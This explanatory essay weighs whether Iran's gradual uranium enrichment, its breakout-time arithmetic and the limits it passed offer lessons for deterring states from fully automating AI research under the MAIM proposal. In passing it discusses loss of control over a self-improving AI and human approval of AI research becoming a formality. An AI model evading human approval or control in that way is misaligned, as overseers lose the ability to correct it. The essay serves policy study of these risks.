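# Iran's Uranium Enrichment and Nuclear Latency as Precedents for Red Lines on AI Research Automation

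## What is the argument from Iran's enrichment to automated AI research?

Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235 and weapons-grade uranium about 90 percent, and enrichment can stop at any level in between. Between the 2000s and the 2020s, Iran went from producing reactor-grade uranium to enriching it to 60 percent, without building a bomb. Other governments declared limits during this period. Iran passed several without a military response, stayed within others for a time, and was attacked in 2025 and 2026.

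The automation of AI research may lie on a similar scale. AI systems already do some of the work of AI researchers and engineers, and their share is growing. Some strategists want states to deter one another from fully automating this work. Critics respond that automation advances gradually, so there is no clear line to enforce. Governments faced a similar problem with Iran's centrifuges for years, and a long public record shows how they fared.

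### Deterrence and red lines

To deter someone from an action is to make it less attractive by attaching an unwelcome consequence to it. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, breaks deterrence into an unwanted action, a red line and a threat. One state, the deterrer, wants another to refrain from the action. It declares a red line, a limit whose crossing is supposed to bring a punitive or preventive response, and threatens that response. MIRI's example is American policy on Taiwan. The unwanted action is a large-scale Chinese attack, and the red line is the start of such an attack. This red line is implicit, since Washington keeps its intentions ambiguous. The threat combines possible military intervention with severe economic harm.

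MIRI gives seven conditions for deterrence to succeed. Three concern the red line. The other side must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing it, and the deterrer must be able to detect a crossing and communicate clearly where the line is. The threat must be credible in both capability and will. Finally, the threatened state must stand to lose more than it would gain by crossing the line, and it must respond to costs and benefits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which sets out research questions on AI policy, has a similar list and gives an example of a red line, which is training a model that reaches some advanced level of skill in cyberattack.

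Theorists also distinguish threats of denial, meant to convince the other side that its action will fail, from threats of punishment, meant to convince it that the harm it suffers will outweigh the gains even if it succeeds. Iran has faced both denial, through the bombing of centrifuge halls, and punishment, through sanctions on its oil exports.

### The proposal: Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They argue that rivals have reason to wreck a state's superintelligence project before it is finished, because that state might dominate every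 other state if it kept control of the AI, or endanger everyone if it lost control.

They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that restrains nuclear powers from attacking each other. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI states, because data centres are easy to find and very hard to protect. To keep the standoff stable, they want states to spell out an escalation ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act of sabotage for the start of a general war. The ladder begins with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, such as hackers degrading a training run, and then to open cyberattacks on power or cooling systems. The higher rungs are physical strikes on data centres and, at the top, broader hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

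A deterrer also has to specify what it wants to deter. The main candidate is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, meaning "fully autonomous AI research and development", as distinct from research that AI merely assists. They imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which on the crudest arithmetic amounts to a million researchers working around the clock. A far smaller gain would still support their argument. If the copies together speed progress up only tenfold, a decade of development fits into a year, and a six-month lead is worth five years at the old pace. They add that a state which starts a recursion at full speed, with the safeguards now available, will very probably lose control of it.

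The definition has two extremes, assisted and fully autonomous, and much possible work falls between them. An AI system might run experiments that a human chose, or it might choose the experiments itself and wait for a human to approve them. That approval might have become a formality. An older call for a red line has the same problem. As *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recounts, an international group of scientists asked in 2024 that no AI system improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

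### Latency, hedging and the threshold

Nuclear scholars have terms for the stages between having no weapons programme and having a bomb, though they often use them interchangeably. Nuclear latency is a state's capacity to build nuclear weapons, whatever its intentions. Japan is the standard example. Levite and Dalton (2026) write in *Demystifying the Nuclear Threshold* that it has had many of the necessary capabilities, especially plutonium reprocessing, since the 1970s and could probably build a weapon within months, but that there is little public evidence of active plans to do so.

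A hedging state deliberately keeps the weapons option open but holds back from using it. A threshold state could build a nuclear device soon after deciding to; Levite and Dalton put the time at roughly three to six months. Iran hedged, and many officials believe it reached the threshold. In a February 2024 television interview, Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared the country's position to that of someone who has made a car's engine and gearbox, each for its own purpose. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called Iran a threshold state based solely on its 60 percent enrichment. Besides fissile material, Levite and Dalton look for progress on the explosive device, delivery and military operations, and for a strategy that ties these together.

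Levite and Dalton use "latency" more narrowly than usual, only for capacity that builds up without any plan for a weapon. In the broader sense Iran had latency too, but it differed from Japan in its purpose. Purpose is hard to observe, and they concede that a commercial energy programme can look the same in its early stages as one that serves as cover for a weapon. There is a rough parallel in AI, where a company that trains a model to write better software also gets a model that is better at AI research, whether or not it wanted one.

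### The objection, step by step

Two essays state the core of the objection. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, ask at which point China would draw its line if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence, and they call this a "salami slicing problem". MIRI uses the same image. Salami tactics are advances by steps each too small to provoke the response that the whole advance would provoke. Set out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

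1. AI systems take over AI research by degrees.
2. A state can approach any threshold on a continuum, and pass it, in small steps.
3. A threat tied to such a threshold loses credibility.
4. Full automation of AI research is therefore a poor trigger for deterrence.

No author appears to have published this argument with Iran's enrichment as its test. The version here takes its premises about AI from critics of MAIM and its case from scholars of nuclear proliferation. MIRI takes its examples of slicing from Ukraine and Taiwan. Wildeford and Delaney treat nuclear weapons as the easy case. They say in a footnote that building a bomb is the red line for states without recognised arsenals, and that this line is "quite clear and visible". Iran's history casts some doubt on that remark, since much of the dispute concerned what Iran might do short of building a bomb.

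The closest published argument is *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 essay that uses the Iran case differently. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year from having a bomb. The essay proposes an AI pause on the same principle, with permitted capabilities capped low enough that even a skilled and well-funded team would need two to three years to get from the cap to dangerous capabilities. It gives little weight to the deal's collapse, which it attributes to politics largely unrelated to the deal's design.

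### What Iran can test

Iran's record offers a direct test of the claim about small steps, because enrichment is a continuum on which outside governments declared limits, and historians can check what happened when Iran approached or passed each one. If the limits gave way one after another with no response, that supports the claim. The 2015 deal is evidence against it. The deal allowed enrichment but set out the limits, and the means of checking them, in 159 pages. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, points out that the US director of national intelligence publicly judged Iran compliant in 2018, three months before President Trump withdrew. Negotiators can therefore draw a sharp line on a continuum by picking a number that inspectors can measure against. Under a vaguer understanding reached after the wars of 2025 and 2026, however, the Carnegie Endowment expects Iran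 to test whether it may dig out buried enriched uranium in the name of environmental protection.

The claim about credibility can be checked in the same way, but with less certainty. A threat's credibility depends on what Iran's leaders believed their adversaries would do, and enrichment levels do not measure that belief. Lebovic (2016), in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, found the metrics behind American red lines on Iran inevitably deficient for a related reason, which was that the policy problem centred on Iran's intent. Iran's history can show that a state may pass a threshold in small steps, since one clear case is enough for that, but it would take many more cases to show that threats of this kind usually lose credibility.

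The first premise, that AI research is being automated gradually, needs evidence about AI rather than centrifuges. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides some. It reports interviews with 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere, conducted in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same progression, in which AI first speeds up human researchers, then handles sub-tasks under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles alone. These are expectations from a non-random sample (182 people were invited), so they give the premise moderate support at best. One researcher at a leading company expected something closer to a sudden change, arguing that human time stops being a constraint once a model can reliably judge its own answers. A real threshold of that kind would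 weaken the first premise and give deterrence a firmer basis.

The interviews also show that, while enrichment is a gradual process measured as a percentage, AI research has no agreed equivalent measure. One forecaster told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it tracks the danger it is supposed to mark. AI research will also be harder for outsiders to observe. In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast nuclear technology, which has observable infrastructure in a narrow niche, with AI, whose civilian and military versions are closely integrated and often work identically.

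If states failed to uphold limits on Iran when inspectors could measure the material to within a few percent, they will probably have at least as much trouble with automated AI research, which they can neither measure nor easily see. A limit that held in Iran is much weaker evidence that a similar one would hold for AI than a failed limit is that it would fail.

The conclusion also assumes that the threat is tied to the far end of the scale, where research is fully autonomous. A government could draw its line elsewhere, and MIRI would prefer to draw it at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. The premises could all be true without ruling out that version of deterrence.

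### The proponents' Iran

Advocates of MAIM also use the Iranian case. *Superintelligence Strategy* takes Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, as its model for covert sabotage, and urges governments to treat advanced AI chips as they treat enriched uranium. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the comparison with Iran more explicit in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics published that September. They write that mutual assured destruction rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM rests on preemption, "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They also argue that the recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence does not require a precise one.

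Iran therefore serves both as a warning that thresholds erode and as a model of prevention. The two readings are compatible, because a government can let another country cross one limit after another and still use force at the end. The earlier lapses may not matter much to someone who only wants the programme stopped, but they matter a good deal for a theory of deterrence, because a state that has to carry out its threat has already failed to deter. How well the force worked is a separate dispute. MIRI also cites Stuxnet to show the limits of sabotage, because the worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

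The proponents' reading gets some support from *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026), which concludes that the nuclear programme in the end undermined Iranian security. If other governments draw the same conclusion about approaching a forbidden capability, the precedent could deter them even though the original threats did not deter Iran. For AI, that depends on governments expecting similar treatment, and a difference between the cases favours the critics on this point. The United States and Israel struck a country that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the states most likely to attempt an intelligence recursion, the United States and China, both have them.

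## How does uranium enrichment work, and how is breakout time calculated?

Inspectors can measure an enrichment level precisely, which makes it attractive as a red line, but it is a poor guide to how far a state is from bomb material. A plant that has enriched uranium to 60 percent has already done about 97 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent, even though 60 is only two-thirds of 90. Breakout time estimates the time remaining in days or months, and it depends on several things besides the enrichment level.

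### Centrifuges and cascades

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. Enrichment increases the share of uranium-235, which can. The two isotopes behave alike chemically, so a plant has to separate them by weight. It first turns the uranium into uranium hexafluoride, a compound that becomes a gas when warmed. Gas molecules containing uranium-235 are lighter than the others by less than 1 percent.

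A gas centrifuge is a hollow cylinder that spins in a vacuum, its wall moving at several hundred metres a second. The spin presses the heavier molecules towards the wall slightly more than the lighter ones. A slow vertical circulation carries the gas richer in uranium-235 to one end and the poorer gas to the other. Scoops at each end draw off the two streams. Engineers call the incoming gas the feed, the richer stream the product and the poorer stream the tails.

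In a single centrifuge, the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is typically only 1.2 to 1.5 times as high in the product as in the tails, and only milligrams of gas pass through each second. Plants therefore connect centrifuges in cascades. Centrifuges working in parallel form a stage and increase the flow, while successive stages increase the enrichment. Each stage sends its product up to the next stage and its tails back down. *Characteristics of the Gas Centrifuge for Uranium Enrichment* (Glaser 2008) reconstructed Iran's basic cascade from details an Iranian official gave in a 2006 interview. The cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, took in 70 grams of gas an hour and yielded 7 grams enriched to 3.5 percent.

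The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material. To enrich uranium beyond 3.5 percent, an operator can feed the product through the cascade again or connect several cascades in series. Each centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, so the cascade adjusts quickly, settling at its new enrichment level within 24 to 48 hours in Glaser's simulations. A plant sized to fuel one commercial power reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

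### Separative work

Engineers count the effort of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The calculation starts from two balances, which appear in MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001). All the uranium that enters a plant must leave it, and so must all the uranium-235:

F = P + W

F·xf = P·xp + W·xw

F, P and W are the masses of uranium in the feed, product and tails (W stands for waste), and xf, xp and xw are the fractions of uranium-235 in each. The separative work is then:

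SWU = P·V(xp) + W·V(xw) − F·V(xf)

V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln(x/(1 − x))

V, the value function, is zero for an even mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches purity in either one. The formula therefore measures how much better sorted the uranium is at the end than at the start. The result is in kilograms, not units of energy. Physicists derived V by requiring that a machine's separative power not depend on the enrichment of the gas inside it. To a good approximation, a centrifuge rated at 5 SWU a year delivers 5 SWU a year whether it is enriching uranium for reactor fuel or for bombs.

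Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent U-235 from natural uranium at 0.711 percent, leaving tails at 0.3 percent. By the mass balances, it needs (0.9 − 0.003)/(0.00711 − 0.003) = 218.2 kg of feed and leaves 217.2 kg of tails. The value function is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each value by its mass gives separative work of 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 SWU.

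That kilogram contains 0.9 kg of uranium-235. The table gives the work needed to produce the same 0.9 kg in less enriched uranium.

| Enrichment level | Uranium holding 0.9 kg of uranium-235 | Separative work | Share of the work to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 24.5 kg | 114 SWU | 59% |
| 5% | 18 kg | 130 SWU | 67% |
| 20% | 4.5 kg | 172 SWU | 89% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 SWU | 97% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 SWU | 100% |

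Much of the work of enrichment comes early because a plant removes most of the uranium-238 before the uranium is fit for a power reactor. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. If no uranium-235 were lost, the plant would reach 3.67 percent uranium-235, enough for power reactor fuel, once it had removed all but 184 of the uranium-238 atoms. At 20 percent, 28 would remain, and at 60 percent, fewer than 5.

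The shares in the table assume an ideal cascade, which never mixes streams of different enrichment and has no losses. They also assume tails of 0.3 percent throughout, although operators can choose a different level. The WISE Uranium Project's *Uranium Enrichment Cost Optimizer* explains that an operator can use more natural uranium to save separative work, or do more separative work to save uranium. Producing a kilogram at 90 percent takes 227 SWU and 176 kg of feed with tails of 0.2 percent, and 170 SWU and 288 kg of feed with tails of 0.4 percent. The share of the work done by the time the uranium reaches 3.67 percent is 63 percent with the lower tails and 56 percent with the higher tails.

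Published shares can differ by more than this. Glaser, describing a four-step plant of Pakistani design meant for Libya, puts 68 percent of the work before 3.5 percent enrichment, 23 percent between 3.5 and 20 percent, 7 percent between 20 and 60 percent, and 2 percent in the last step. The later steps leave tails as rich as natural uranium, which go back to the start. These tails carry away so much uranium-235 that each kilogram of weapons-grade uranium requires 32 kg of 3.5 percent material, although 26 kg would contain as much uranium-235 as the finished kilogram. The first step has to make the extra 6 kg, so its share of the work is larger. Under either set of assumptions, about nine-tenths of the work is done by the time uranium reaches 20 percent enrichment.

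### Where the 20 percent line comes from

Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, traced the 20 percent line between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium to a 1954 American memorandum. Uranium undergoes no change at 20 percent that would explain the line. President Eisenhower had offered to share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, and a policy directive allowed the export of fuel for research reactors so long as it was "of less than weapons grade". No one had officially defined that phrase, and the task fell to Lawrence Hafstad, director of reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission.

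Hafstad reported that uranium enriched to less than about 5 percent could not explode in any quantity, and that the Los Alamos weapons laboratory considered 10 percent unsuitable for any practical weapon. He therefore treated uranium enriched up to 10 percent as safe in unlimited amounts. Between 10 and 20 percent, he would limit a country's total holding to 2/C^1.7 kg, where C is the fraction of uranium-235. This was his estimate of the least uranium that could yield a one-kiloton explosion. The formula gives about 31 kg at 20 percent and 2.3 kg at 93 percent. He thought a bomb made of 20 percent uranium would take "the utmost ingenuity".

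The upper limit of 20 percent was a compromise with reactor performance. American research reactors ran on weapons-grade fuel, and a reactor using fuel enriched to 20 percent needed only 20 to 25 percent more uranium-235 to perform as well.

The limit on quantity soon failed, because a single reactor of a popular export type held 20 to 30 kg of 20 percent uranium. In 1958 the United States dropped the limit on enrichment as well, and by 1978 it had exported almost 18 tonnes of highly enriched uranium as research-reactor fuel. Fear of proliferation then revived the 20 percent enrichment limit, which an international study in 1980 called "a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use. Brown and Glaser found that the limit on quantity, which was supposed to make 20 percent safe, had by then been out of use for decades and was later forgotten.

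Some physicists now dispute the 20 percent threshold. Several designs for small reactors would use uranium enriched to between 10 and 20 percent. In June 2024 Scott Kemp and four colleagues argued in *Science* that this fuel has weapons potential, and the American Nuclear Society published a rebuttal that September. Both sides wanted the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) to assess the risk. In January 2025 the NNSA's head was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025).

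The 20 percent line still matters in practice because the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, applies different rules on either side of it. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA classes uranium at 20 percent or more as "direct use" material, which a state could make into a bomb without enriching it further. It estimates that a state would need one to three weeks to turn unirradiated compounds of such uranium into metal bomb components, compared with three to twelve months for uranium below 20 percent. Crossing the line also helps to indicate a state's purpose because, as Levite and Dalton note, enrichment above 20 percent has few legitimate peaceful applications.

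This history suggests that a line does not have to fall at a natural break in a process. Governments have organised inspections and export policy around 20 percent enrichment for decades, though the figure began as a trade-off and its technical basis is in dispute. Its acceptance does not show that a threat attached to it would have deterred anyone.

### A bomb's worth of uranium

A breakout estimate needs a target quantity, usually 25 kg. This figure comes from the IAEA's "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched below 20 percent.

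Journalists and analysts often count 25 kg of uranium rather than 25 kg of uranium-235. *Iran nears nuclear bomb yardstick as enriched uranium stock grows* (Rushton 2022) defines a bomb's worth as 25 kg of uranium at 90 percent, which contains only 22.5 kg of uranium-235. A full significant quantity at that level is 27.8 kg of uranium and takes about 11 percent more enrichment work. At 60 percent it is 41.7 kg, according to *Entering Dangerous, Uncharted Waters* (Albright and Burkhard 2022), and many accounts of Iran round this to "42 kg." The paper adds that this much 60 percent uranium would be enough for a relatively compact explosive without further enrichment.

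The confusion matters more at lower enrichment. Arms Control Wonk (2012), a nuclear policy blog, examined an Israeli intelligence official's claim that Iran had enough material for four weapons. It pointed out that even 100 kg of 20 percent uranium contains only 20 kg of uranium-235, which is less than one significant quantity.

Moore (2025) stresses in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that the significant quantity is also not the minimum needed for a bomb. It allows for losses in manufacture, and a skilled designer may need less. For plutonium, the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. Moore explains that adopting the lower figure would require inspections about twice as often, which the underfunded agency can hardly afford. The target quantity in a breakout estimate therefore reflects physics and, to some extent, inspection budgets.

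### From work to time

In its simplest form, breakout time is the separative work still needed divided by the work a plant can do in a year. Suppose a state has 42 kg of uranium at 60 percent and wants 25 kg at 90 percent. Enriching it would take about 60 separative work units (SWU) and leave 17 kg of tails at about 16 percent. Making the same product from natural uranium would take about 4,800 SWU, or 80 times as much.

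The state needs only half the work that the table of shares might suggest, because it accepts very rich tails. Before rounding, about 2.5 percent of the work remains after 60 percent enrichment, and 2.5 percent of 4,800 SWU is 120. Stripping the tails down to 0.3 percent would save about 4 kg of the 60 percent uranium but take nearly twice the work, so a state in a hurry would accept the waste.

Converting separative work into time requires knowing how much work each centrifuge does in a year. The Washington Institute's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* gives about 1 SWU a year for the IR-1, Iran's oldest model, and 3 to 5 for two later models. Glaser had estimated 2 to 3 SWU a year for the Pakistani design that the IR-1 copies, so estimates that use his figure give much shorter times. The next table assumes 1 SWU a year for the IR-1, 5 for an advanced centrifuge, and 164 centrifuges per cascade.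 Its last row shows the 5,060 IR-1s that the 2015 nuclear deal let Iran operate.

| Machines | Capacity per year | From 42 kg at 60% | From natural uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cascade of IR-1s | 164 SWU | about 4.4 months | about 29 years |
| One advanced cascade | 820 SWU | about 27 days | about 5.9 years |
| 5,060 IR-1s | 5,060 SWU | about 4 days | about 11.5 months |

These times assume ideal conditions and exclude any work on the bomb itself. Published estimates for Iran are roughly similar. The Algemeiner's *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days* (2023) quotes an estimate from the Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, which assumed 40 kg at 60 percent and three or four advanced cascades. For that starting stock, the formula gives 67 SWU, which would take between 7 and 17 days at 3 to 5 SWU per machine a year. NTD's *Iran Has Enough Uranium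 Near Weapons-Grade for a Bomb, IAEA Report Shows*, published a year earlier, cites a senior diplomat who estimated three to four weeks and expected the IAEA to notice within two or three days.

A state can shorten its breakout time without raising its enrichment level. One way is to add centrifuges. Iran's operating capacity rose from 12,600 to 16,600 SWU a year within a single reporting period in 2022, according to the *Analysis of Sept 2022 IAEA Iran Verification Report* (2022). For a state starting from natural uranium, that increase alone would cut the ideal time to produce 25 kg from 140 days to 106. Another way is to use better centrifuges. In theory, a centrifuge's output rises with the fourth power of its wall speed, or about the square in very fast machines, so stronger rotor materials that allow faster rotation can raise output sharply.

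A larger stockpile of enriched uranium also shortens the time, because part of the enrichment work is already done. By Glaser's figures, about 2,000 centrifuges fed with uranium enriched to 3.5 percent make as much weapons-grade uranium in a year as about 6,000 fed with natural uranium. This advantage ends when the stockpile runs out. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) estimated that ten cascades of advanced IR-6 centrifuges at Fordow, Iran's underground plant, could make 92 kg of weapons-grade uranium in the first third of a month but only 53 kg in the rest. Output would probably drop because the plant would use up its most enriched feed first.

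Breakout time also depends on how the operator arranges the cascades. Glaser compared two methods. In batch recycling, the operator leaves the pipework alone and passes the uranium through ordinary cascades again, enriching it from 3.5 percent to about 16 percent and then, at a slower flow, to 91 percent. In the other method, the operator rebuilds some cascades and connects them in series, which can take weeks or months of preparation. Rebuilding is far better for a state starting from natural uranium, because batch recycling needs more than twice the enrichment work for each kilogram produced. That advantage disappears if the state has a large stock of 3.5 percent uranium, because batch recycling then produces slightly more per year and can begin at once, although it uses almost three times as much of the stock.

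Negotiators of the 2015 deal wanted a breakout time of one year, so they had to limit the stockpile and the number of centrifuges as well as the enrichment level. The deal allowed Iran 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at 3.67 percent, which contains about 203 kg of uranium and took about 940 SWU to produce. Starting with that stockpile shortens the 11.5 months in the table to about nine. *Coming Up Short*, a more detailed calculation on the blog strategicsimplicity, also gives nine months. It assumes that Iran adds two cascades a month, and estimates seven months to accumulate enough 3.67 percent uranium and just under two to enrich it to 90 percent. Adding time to reconfigure the cascades, which the post acknowledges is a guess, brings the total close to a year.

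Breakout time also depends on how many weapons the analyst assumes Iran wants. Iran Watch's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* assumes that Iran would want at least five warheads, its original goal, before it rushed to build a bomb. An analyst who assumes a single weapon will report a shorter time from the same stockpile and centrifuges.

Breakout time therefore tracks the danger better than the enrichment level does, but it is harder to use as a red line. In 2019 the Trump administration declared any reduction in Iran's one-year breakout time unacceptable. Nephew (2019), in *The New Red Line on Iran Will Fail*, objected that Iran could respect such a line only if it could tell when it was about to cross it. Because breakout estimates depend on a range of assumptions, he thought Tehran and Washington were unlikely to place the line at the same point, and he saw a high risk of miscalculation. He also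 did not think a fall below one year was itself an emergency, because before the deal Iran had needed only a few months and the United States had been confident that it could stop a breakout by force.

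## Which limits did Iran pass, and what followed each time?

Iran first defied a binding international limit on its enrichment in 2006, when the UN Security Council told it to stop enriching uranium. Over the next two decades it passed several more limits. Other governments replied with sanctions, censure, negotiation and covert sabotage. None openly attacked an enrichment plant until June 2025, when Iran already had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for about ten bombs. Some limits did hold for a while. From 2014 to 2019 Iran kept to the ceilings in two successive deals, and inspectors have never found it accumulating uranium enriched to 90 percent.

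| Date | What Iran did | The limit and who set it | Iran's stated reason | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2006 | Restarted enrichment at Natanz | No enrichment (IAEA Board, then Security Council) | Peaceful research; its earlier suspension was voluntary | Five Security Council resolutions by 2008, three with sanctions |
| February 2010 | Enriched to 19.8% | No enrichment (Security Council) | Fuel for a research reactor in Tehran | A further sanctions resolution |
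| September 2012 to November 2013 | Kept making near-20% uranium but held less than 200 kg of it as gas | A bomb's worth of near-20% uranium (Netanyahu) | Research reactor fuel | No attack; an interim deal |
| January 2014 | Stopped enriching above 5% | 5% (interim deal) | Compliance | Limited sanctions relief |
| January 2016 | Came down to 3.67% and 300 kg | 2015 agreement | Compliance | Wider relief, until the US withdrew in May 2018 |
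| July 2019 | Exceeded 300 kg, then 3.67% | 2015 agreement | American withdrawal and sanctions | More American sanctions |
| January 2021 | Enriched to 20% | 2015 agreement | A new Iranian law aimed at sanctions relief | European protests, then talks |
| April 2021 | Enriched to 60% | 2015 agreement | Sabotage at Natanz | More talks; IAEA Board censure in 2022 |
| January 2023 | Produced traces near 84% | No separate limit below 90% | Unintended fluctuations | Questions from inspectors |
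| November 2023 | Sped up 60% production again | Informal understanding with the US | None published | No censure until mid-2024 |
| June 2025 | Held 440.9 kg at 60% | 2015 agreement, which Iran no longer observed | Peaceful programme | Israeli and American strikes |

### A demand for zero

In November 2003 Iran told the IAEA that it would suspend all enrichment work. Over the next two years it widened, narrowed and renewed the suspension, which it described as voluntary. In January 2006 it announced that research would resume. Enrichment tests restarted the following month at the pilot plant at Natanz, and the main plant there opened a year later. These dates come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2010), one of the agency's regular reports to its Board of Governors.

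The IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. In July the Council demanded that Iran halt enrichment, and by 2010 it had passed six resolutions on Iran, four of them with sanctions. Iran kept enriching, and by the end of January 2010 it had made about 2,065 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride gas. By November 2013 the total was 10,357 kg (IAEA, 2013), and Iran had installed more than 19,000 centrifuges at its two largest enrichment plants.

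The Council's limit was clear because it banned all enrichment, and inspectors could see every quarter that Iran was disobeying. The vagueness of a gradual scale therefore cannot be the only reason limits on enrichment fail. Iran also broke the ban outright rather than in small steps, so the episode is a poor example of salami slicing.

Iran's move to enrich uranium to nearly 20 percent looks more like one small step in a series. A research reactor in Tehran ran on fuel of about that level, and Crail reported in *Iran Raising Uranium-Enrichment Level* that the fuel would run out later in 2010. Iran had rejected a proposal to export 70 percent of its enriched uranium and receive fuel rods later, according to BASIC, a London research group. On 8 February, the IAEA received a letter in which Iran said it would enrich uranium to that level itself. The agency asked Iran to wait until inspectors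 had adjusted their procedures. When inspectors reached the pilot plant on 10 February, they learned that Iran had started the enrichment the previous evening.

Only one cascade at the plant could enrich uranium to near 20 percent. Within two days it had reached 19.8 percent, just inside the low-enriched category. On 14 February Iran moved about 1,950 kg of low-enriched uranium gas, nearly its whole stock, to the plant's feed station. The IAEA objected that Iran should have given inspectors enough notice to prepare, and the Security Council added sanctions that June. In December 2011 Iran also began making near-20 percent uranium at Fordow, the underground plant it had disclosed in 2009.

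### Netanyahu's line of 2012

On 27 September 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, held up a cartoon of a bomb at the UN General Assembly and drew a red line across it with a marker. Accounts soon differed on what the line meant. Israel National News' *Netanyahu draws the line* placed it at enough uranium enriched to 90 percent for a bomb. *Did Obama Best Bibi's Red Line* (2013), from Harvard's Belfer Center, placed it at 250 kg of uranium enriched to 20 percent. The line is also easy to misremember as the 20 percent enrichment level itself.

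In the official transcript, *PM Netanyahu's Speech to the United Nations General Assembly in New York*, Netanyahu (2012) described three stages, in which Iran would accumulate enough low-enriched, then medium-enriched, then highly enriched uranium for a first bomb. He said Iran had finished the first stage and was "well into the second stage". He put the line "before Iran completes the second stage". By the end of that stage, he said, Iran would be a few months or weeks from having enough material for a weapon. He gave no specific enrichment level or weight of uranium.

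His line was an amount of medium-enriched uranium, enough to yield one bomb after further enrichment. He cannot have meant the 20 percent level, since Iran had reached it two and a half years earlier, or 90 percent, which belongs to the third stage. Arms Control Wonk inferred at the time that he was counting in significant quantities, the IAEA's measure of a bomb's worth.

Netanyahu did not say what would happen if Iran crossed the line. He called the enrichment plants the only nuclear installations "that we can definitely see and credibly target", and predicted that Iran would back down. He drew the line alone, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Benjamin Netanyahu* reported that the United States had refused to set an ultimatum.

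Others put a number on the limit. Shashank Joshi, a researcher at a British defence institute, was quoted by Israel National News as saying that Israeli officials widely used a figure of 240 kg in private. He thought they must understand that this implied Iran could make anything up to that amount. Other estimates ran from 225 to 250 kg. These weights refer to uranium hexafluoride gas, which is about two-thirds uranium. The Arms Control Association's *Netanyahu's Iran Nuclear Timeline* started from the 91.4 kg that Iran held in August 2012, added 14.8 kg a month, and found that Iran would have enough by May 2013, which matched Netanyahu's own forecast of spring or summer 2013.

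Iran did not reach that amount in May. It kept producing near-20 percent gas at almost the same rate but turned much of it into uranium oxide, a solid used in reactor fuel. The August 2012 output comes from another IAEA (2012) report with the same title, and the November 2012 figures come from the Arms Control Association's *The November 2012 IAEA Report on Iran and Its Implications*. For February 2013, the total output comes from *Understanding the Current State of the Iranian Nuclear Challenge* (2013) by JCFA, an Israeli think tank, and the figure for the remaining gas comes from The Forward's *Obama Won't Trip Over Netanyahu's Iran 'Red Line'*.

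| IAEA report | Near-20% gas produced since 2010 | Still held as gas |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 kg | 91 kg |
| November 2012 | 232 kg | about 135 kg |
| February 2013 | 280 kg | 167 kg |
| August 2013 | 373 kg | about 186 kg |
| November 2013 | 410 kg | about 196 kg |

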